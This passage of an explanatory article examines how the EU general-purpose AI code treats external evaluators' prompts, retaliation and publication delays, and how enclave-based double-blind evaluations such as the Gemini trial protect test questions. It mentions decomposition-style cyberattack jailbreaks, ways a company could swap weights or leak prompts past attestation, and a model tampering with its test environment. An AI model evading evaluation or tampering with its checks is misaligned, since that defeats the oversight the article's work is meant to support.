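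A signatory therefore needs permission even to keep prompts from a test that is part of its formal assessment, but under Measure 3.5 it needs permission only to train on them. There is a reasonable case for the difference, since Measure 3.5 is meant to uncover dangers in a model that people are already using, and it would be strange to stop the company from examining what evaluators find. But "mitigate" also covers fixing a problem before the evaluators publish, which many of them worry about. If the university team got access to Claude Fable 5.2 under this measure and found that the model helped with cyberattacks when they were broken into small steps, the code would allow Anthropic to study the conversations and block the method before the paper came out.

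The ban on training is also narrow, because the chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A small classifier that blocks hacking requests wouldn't normally fit that definition, so on a literal reading a signatory could train one on the team's prompts without asking. The code itself lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. A signatory might read the ban more broadly, but an evaluator who wants that protection should get it in writing.

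It is also unclear what counts as "evaluation results". If the phrase means only scores and conclusions, Measure 3.5 does not limit the storage of prompts. A broader reading that includes inputs and outputs seems better, because the code introduces the ban on training on them with "in particular", as though they were part of the results.

Both provisions exempt models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed. A signatory may also do without outside evaluators in its formal assessment if it searched early and couldn't find qualified ones. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

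### Retaliation and the thirty business days

Signatories also promise, in Measure 3.5, not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The code gives no examples of technical retaliation, though closing an evaluator's account would presumably count. The promise holds as long as evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
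2. They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't intentionally do anything with their access that would seriously endanger the public.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat.
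5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly.

The first three conditions include the word "intentionally," so researchers who extracted a real phone number from ChatGPT while testing its memory wouldn't have lost protection merely because the number appeared. They would still have had to handle it carefully.

The fifth condition also binds the company. Its disclosure procedure must state that the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If the university team reports a flaw on Monday 7 December 2026, the period ends on 20 January 2027, assuming Christmas Day and New Year's Day are the only holidays. The 90-day period that security researchers often allow would end on 7 March.

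The company can take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk. A working method for getting the model to help with a cyberattack might well qualify, but a finding that the model hides its mistakes probably wouldn't, since readers could do little harm with it. The code sets no maximum for these delays and designates nobody to settle disputes about them.

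The limit applies only to delaying publication. The company could still fix the flaw first, so the team still needs saved outputs and published hashes.

Judging by their position in the text, the 30-day limit and the promise against retaliation cover evaluators who receive access under Measure 3.5. The code is vaguer about publication by evaluators in a formal assessment. A signatory must include any available reports from them in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office for each model, in a way that lets them "maintain control over the publication of their findings". But it must also respect existing confidentiality agreements, and evaluators who need confidential commercial information must agree to protect it before they qualify. Because these evaluators have a weaker promise about publishing than those under Measure 3.5, despite a stronger one about their data, they should negotiate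 a publication date before they start.

### Three evaluators and a thirty-day log

The code has no rule on the 30-day logs that providers keep by default, so readers can only infer whether such logs are compatible with it. Suppose the university team runs its 300 cyberattack scenarios in three different roles.

| The team's role | Rule that applies | Is a default 30-day log compatible with it? (inference) | Can the provider train its main models on the test? |
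|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator appointed before release | Appendix 3.5 | Only with the team's express permission | Only with permission, since it would have to store the text first |
| Researcher given access after release | Measure 3.5 | Yes, if the provider uses the log only to assess and reduce systemic risk | Only with express permission |
| Academic with an ordinary API key | Probably neither | Yes | The provider's own terms decide |

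As an appointed evaluator, the team could reasonably object to any log of its prompts. Even ZDR might not be enough, because the promise covers analysing as well as storing, and misuse classifiers still process ZDR traffic. On a strict reading of the promise, the provider would have to switch off the classifiers for this test or ask the team's permission to run them. A provider could argue that a classifier that discards the text doesn't undermine the test's integrity. That reading is possible, but it makes the promise's wording about permission rather pointless.

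In practice, a provider can make the permission a term of the access agreement. A small organisation that badly wants to test an unreleased model has little leverage to refuse, but it could offer a narrower permission. For example, it could let the provider store prompts for 30 days for security purposes only, and bar the team that trains the model from reading them.

Another part of the code may require the provider to keep some of the test scenarios. A Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. If this requirement covers external evaluations, the team would have to let the provider keep at least five of its 300 scenarios, or arrange to send them directly to the AI Office. The code allows evaluators to report directly to the AI Office about the access they received, but has no explicit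 provision for sending samples this way.

The team has less to object to as a researcher with access after release. A provider may keep the team's prompts to study a systemic risk, and cyberattacks are one of the four systemic risks every signatory must consider. But an ordinary log has other uses, such as customer support at OpenAI. To keep its promise, a signatory would therefore have to separate these evaluators' results from the rest of the log or restrict who may use them. A legal hold could still force the signatory to keep the results.

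The purpose limit could matter more for a study of a milder failing, such as flattering users. The provider might struggle to connect the results to any systemic risk, and would then have no permitted reason to keep them. A team studying flattery would also be less likely to get access. The honesty scenarios fall in between, because the code mentions deception as one way people could lose control of a model.

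The team, as academics using an ordinary API key, probably gets neither promise. The promises in Measure 3.5 directly follow the paragraphs on free access and applications, and they refer to the evaluators' "access" and to "such test runs", so they most naturally read as protecting people the company has accepted. A company also couldn't easily apply special rules to evaluators it doesn't know about. The team might still argue that it is covered, because the glossary defines "independent external" by a person's or organisation's freedom from the company's money, management and control, and a university that pays for its own tokens has plenty of that freedom.

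The code may even encourage providers to look more closely at the academic's traffic. Its examples of monitoring include privacy-preserving logging of a model's inputs and outputs. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could support their risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A German account of the same meeting, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, links that discussion to Measure 3.5.

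The academic's best option is to apply for access as an evaluator. The glossary's definition does not require evaluators to live in Europe, so an American team could apply too. The team would have to identify itself and probably describe its study, as it would when asking for ZDR, but in return it would get a stated limit on what the provider may do with the results.

### Why companies might resist, and three levels of access

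Before release, signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the code leaves "adequate" open to interpretation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties that companies face in offering more.

Letting evaluators retrain a model or inspect its safety classifiers creates security risks. They may learn how to get around the model's safeguards, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Providing access also takes staff time, often just before a launch, to build the secure access, supervise it and answer questions.

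The helpful-only model seems to me the hardest case for Appendix 3.5.

A company must give outside evaluators a model that won't refuse anything, and unless they give permission, it may not keep or study what they ask the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails that record who connected and what they did. An audit trail is a kind of log, so it would comply with the rule only if it recorded times and operations but not the text of the test, or if the evaluators agreed to let it record more.

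Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels, so that companies, evaluators and regulators can describe an arrangement in the same terms. They match each level to one of the standards in the code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and see outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
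| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also see all internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive information | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They proposed the match between levels and standards themselves, and they expect the standards to change over time. The levels describe only how much evaluators can see of the model, not how much the company can see of the test. A team with AL3 access on the company's computers could inspect every part of the model while the company stored every prompt, and a team with AL1 access could have an agreement that the company keeps nothing. An evaluator therefore has to negotiate the two separately.

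The code also addresses time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually got days rather than weeks. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Short deadlines leave evaluators less time to build their own grading system or argue over a permission clause.

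### Checking whether signatories keep the promises

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company follows the rule. Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full report must describe the access that evaluators received, but the code doesn't require it to state whether the company stored their prompts or asked permission. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety work aligns with the code, but a general description like this can't establish how a company handled a particular evaluator's data.

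The AI Office can ask model providers directly about stored prompts, and its August requests about external evaluations could have done so. Its formal requests are legally binding, and companies risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission has also opened one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The whistleblower tool may be more useful here, because an evaluator would rarely know that a company had kept a test, while an employee might.

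Evaluators could make checking easier by stating in their reports which provision they worked under, what they allowed the company to store, and for how long. This would take a sentence or two and wouldn't reveal any test questions.

The AI Office has recently concentrated on who counts as a suitable evaluator. In July, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and in October it published its current views, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scoring could affect who gets the code's protections, since both promises cover only evaluators who are independent of the company.

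The AI Office has now turned to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks experts on what grounds a provider might redact or delay these evaluators' findings, and for how long. The AI Office will discuss the answers at a workshop in January 2027. Companies are likely to ask for more than 30 business days, because embedded evaluators may see training data, incident records and unreleased models.

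## Testing a model without showing its owner the questions

The European code restricts what a company may do with an evaluator's questions after receiving them. A double-blind evaluation is meant to stop the company from ever getting a readable copy. It also hides the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from the evaluator. (OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has a different purpose, which is to search customers' text for misuse.)

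In *Double Blind Evals*, first released on 27 August 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues describe what they believe is the first such test of a company's closed model. Outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google worked with four other organisations on the trial: OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software; AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), which promotes outside audits of AI companies; MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

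Normally either the evaluator or the company has to take a risk. An evaluator who uses the API sends its questions to the company. To run the model privately, the evaluator needs a copy of the weights, which are valuable and could be dangerous if stolen. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

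### Why memory encryption is not enough

The trial ran in a secure enclave. The processor creates a temporary key when an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone in the data centre who inspected the memory chips would find only scrambled data.

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect customers who rent a computer from a cloud company they don't fully trust. In a double-blind test, two such customers share a machine and also need protection from each other. If the university team sends its 300 scenarios into an enclave where Google's program runs the model, the program has to receive each scenario in readable form. If the program contained an instruction to send a copy to another Google server, memory encryption wouldn't stop it, because the program is already inside the enclave.

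Both sides therefore need to know what every program in the enclave can do. Trask and colleagues explain this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running that program before sending a balance.

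In the millionaires example, both parties can read the whole program. In a model evaluation, neither side wants to show the other all of its code, because the company's program contains trade secrets and the evaluator's grading program may reveal the test.

### From launch to shutdown

If the university team and Google agreed to run the 300 scenarios this way, the test would go roughly as follows:

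1. One side rents a suitable machine and launches the enclave. That side can switch the machine off but gets no other special powers. The operating system leaves out remote login, so an administrator can't get in later and change the programs.
2. The machine measures its software. It calculates a hash of each layer as it loads, from the firmware up to the application. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
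3. Each side verifies the signed report. This check is called attestation. The team sends a fresh random number that the report has to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. Both sides submit their programs and approve each other's. Each can black out secret parts, provided those parts pass an automatic check.
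5. Google sends in the weights and the team sends in the scenarios, both through encrypted connections. OpenMined's software, PySyft, can also accept them before step 4 is complete, because it runs nothing until both sides have approved.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and scenarios internally and runs the test.
7. The enclave releases the result to whichever side the two agreed on beforehand, or to both.
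8. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

The third step works only if the team knows which software a hash stands for. Reproducible builds solve this. The developer publishes the source code and sets up the build so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. The team can compile the code itself or rely on someone else who has. One honest person who compiles the source and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a developer who substituted different software.

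The automatic check in the fourth step uses an allowlist of the functions that hidden code may call. The list includes functions that only calculate, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and excludes any that can send data out, such as starting a network server. A model's program consists largely of ordinary operations from open-source libraries, and the secret is mostly in how the company combines them. The team could therefore approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't send the scenarios anywhere.

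Releasing the model's answers only to the evaluator also keeps Google from learning the questions through them. If Google received the answers, hidden code could in principle disguise parts of the questions as answers, even if every function it called was on the allowlist.

### What happened in the Gemini trial

AVERI ran the main test with prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's set of safety questions. MLCommons keeps some of these prompts in reserve, and the trial used a selection that no model had processed. The selected prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality rules, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards.

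The enclave ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypted the main memory and one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. Google streamed the Gemini weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them.

Singapore's institute then evaluated the same model separately, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

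AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial of the procedure, which OpenMined carried out with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own. The UK institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of a confidential test.

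| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, which was already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unused AILuminate prompts; separately, Singapore's private prompts |
| Machine | An H100 on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 on Google's cloud |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Could both sides inspect all the evaluation code? | Yes | No |
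| Published timing | 28 minutes 3 seconds | None |

The 2026 trial was the more serious test because both sides had something to lose. But the 2024 trial separated the roles better because Anthropic owned neither the cloud nor the service that verified the enclave, whereas Google owned both in 2026.

### Computing time and people's time

*Double Blind Evals* is mainly evidence that such a test can be completed. It doesn't report the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. Its figure for the extra computing work, under 5%, comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. The 2024 team also cited a figure of under 5% instead of measuring the overhead.

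Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft measured the overhead on other models in *TRUCE* (2024). They ran four models on an H100 with its confidential mode off and then on. For Llama 2 7B, the largest language model they named by size, the time per sample rose from 0.05298 to 0.05354 seconds, or about 1%. For BERT, which is much smaller, it rose from 0.00137 to 0.00161 seconds, or about 18%. These are averages over only ten samples, and the difference for BERT is a fraction of a millisecond. Overhead of under 5% therefore seems believable for a language model of moderate size, though it isn't a fixed property of the chip.

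An evaluator would hardly notice even an 18% slowdown on 300 scenarios. Coordinating people takes more time. In 2024, even with everyone involved on a single call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The people on the call could be relaxed because the data was public.

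When the secrets are real, the parties also need legal agreements and a careful code review. *Double Blind Evals* identifies this work as the main bottleneck, though it doesn't estimate how many hours it would take in 2026. The university team can choose some retention controls in its account settings, but this option would require Google to prepare a copy of the model for the enclave and assign engineers and lawyers to the test. A company might do that for a national safety institute, but it has much less reason to do it for a small lab that wants to publish the model's failures.

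New laws may give companies a stronger reason to standardize how they admit outside testers. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. The audits check compliance with the law, so they won't necessarily include private safety tests, but companies that have to admit auditors every year would still have some reason to build a procedure they can reuse.

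### How well the trial hid the questions from Google

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical paper supports a weaker claim.

The main gap was in the code review. Google runs Gemini with its own software, and the project's engineers decided that rebuilding it from open-source components would take too much work. Some of Google's code therefore stayed in the enclave, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect this code and that the allowlist didn't cover it.

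That gap matters because the allowlist is supposed to stop the model owner's program from copying the questions out. AVERI had to rely partly on Google for the code it didn't cover. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same computer. These suit a sealed machine, but using them doesn't by itself prevent a program from also opening a connection to the outside. *Double Blind Evals* reports no test of whether the uninspected code could do so.

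AVERI also relied on Google to confirm what the machine was running, because Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a dishonest cloud company can't read a customer's data without the chip maker's help. In principle, Google could vouch for a machine running altered software, possibly without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

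Reproducible builds would have helped expose altered software, but the trial didn't fully have them. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the source can't get the same file. AVERI could compare the reported hash with the one Google published, but it couldn't independently confirm that this hash matched the published source code.

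Google therefore supplied the model, the uninspected code, the cloud, the operating system and the verification. This arrangement offers only limited reassurance to an evaluator who thinks Google might deliberately steal the questions. To steal them, Google would have had to hide code that leaked them or defeat the attestation, and nothing suggests that it did either. Both would be far harder to excuse than reading a log it already holds.

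The trial's setup gives much stronger protection against accidental leaks. Prompts in an ordinary API log can end up in training data by mistake. In the enclave, the readable prompts were in encrypted memory on a temporary machine, and only AVERI handled the decrypted answers. An accidental leak would have required Google's code to send the prompts out of a machine designed to prevent this. This protects the owner of a private test set better than a promise not to keep logs.

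A later trial could separate the roles again by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier. Google would then have to put its weights in a competitor's data centre and trust the enclave to protect them. If Google declined, evaluators might reasonably ask why they should trust an enclave in Google's data centre with their questions, although stolen weights would probably do far more damage than stolen questions.

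Hardware flaws can also compromise enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes another enclave system for safety tests, cites several kinds of attack, including some that reveal secrets through side effects such as timing and one that exploits memory aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. If the attestation report includes the software's version, users can reject versions with known vulnerabilities, but this doesn't help with data that has already leaked.

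### What the company can still learn

A company that never sees the questions may still learn the findings before the public does. Google could have learned from AVERI's confidential report that the model was weak on, say, cyberattacks, and worked on that weakness before the report's findings became public. An evaluator who wants to publish first should have the enclave release the result only to the evaluator, and should not promise the company a report before publication.

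The company has to take part, so it knows that a test is happening, who is running it and probably its general subject. It also chooses which weights to load. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the evaluator can't examine the weights, which the company loads as secret data. A dishonest company could therefore load a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells.

The university team could check for a swapped model by writing 30 extra scenarios that it doesn't mind revealing. It would run them in the enclave and through the public API, then compare the answers. Large differences would be a warning, although they could also come from different settings or from filters that the company applies only to its public service. Similar answers would make a swap less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since the company could load a version that behaves differently only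 on certain subjects.

### Larger and more dangerous models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a convenient choice because it fits on one chip. It was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and Google had made it generally available in July 2025, a year before the trial. The largest models are much harder to fit. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model alone take up 1,000 gigabytes. The H100 used in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that size would need at least 13 H100s, plus room for its working data.

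Every connection between those chips needs encryption as well. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems can encrypt the links among up to eight chips, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The best result in the company's measurements was 98% of the speed without protection. A model that spans several machines also needs encrypted connections between them, which *Double Blind Evals* gives as the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages, even encrypted ones, could reveal something about how a model works.

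*Double Blind Evals* also speculates that enclaves could help test models that are very good at hacking, because if such a model altered its test environment, the software's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the paper's procedure calculates hashes as the software loads, and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. To catch a change halfway through a test, the machine would have to keep measuring its software, and the trial didn't test this.

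### Whom evaluators have to trust under other methods

Enclaves are one of five options in TRUCE, a system that Rajore and colleagues built for tests with private questions. The evaluator can use the company's API and trust the company not to train on the questions. If the model is open, the evaluator can run it on its own computer, but readers then have to trust the evaluator to run the test properly. The two sides can also give their secrets to a third party, use an enclave, or use secure multi-party computation, in which their computers exchange encrypted messages to work out the result together without either side learning the other's data.

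Multi-party computation removes the need to trust a chip maker or cloud company. The efficient versions assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure, but slower versions can avoid this assumption. Both sides must also know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), which companies often keep secret.

This method is also much slower. Llama 2 7B took 12.269 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as without protection. Testing it on 5,153 samples required the two computers to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with 25.53 gigabytes to load the model and data into an enclave. At the same rate, 300 samples would take about an hour and 11,600 gigabytes of traffic. A well-equipped lab could manage that for a small model, but the university team's scenarios are longer than those samples and the models it wants to test are much larger.

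Zero-knowledge proofs address a different problem, that a company might lie about its model's score. They let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing all the data that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies them to a model's test results. The company runs the test and publishes the results with a proof and a hash of the model's weights. Anyone can then check that the weights behind that hash produced those results, without seeing the weights.

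In the standard version, the questions are public. South and colleagues also describe a version in which the public sees only a hash of the test. But the company needs the questions to produce the proof, so the method doesn't help an evaluator who wants to hide a test from the company.

| Method | Who can read the questions? | What the evaluator has to trust to keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| Company's API | The evaluator and the company | The company |
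| Open model on the evaluator's computer | The evaluator | Its own security |
| Third party | The evaluator and the third party | The third party |
| Enclave, as designed | The evaluator | The chip makers, the attestation and the approved code |
| Enclave, as in the Gemini trial | The evaluator, if the safeguards held | All of these, plus Google's uninspected code and verification service |
| Multi-party computation | The evaluator | The cryptography and, in efficient versions, the company's adherence to the procedure |
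| Zero-knowledge proof | The evaluator and the company, and by default the public | The company, if the questions are private |

The proofs are also far too slow for leading models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, although checking a proof took less than three seconds. Each token of an answer needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours if one computer made the proofs one after another. Many computers could share the work, but each would need to handle a key of 219 gigabytes.

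The hash of the weights could still be useful in a double-blind test. If the enclave calculated the hash and included it in the result, an evaluator who repeated the test could check, without seeing the weights, that the company had loaded the same ones. Linking that hash to the model behind the public API would be harder. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge a company to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. *Attestable Audits* points to a less demanding option, in which an enclave attests to the calculation. This works much like such a proof, provided the customer trusts the hardware.
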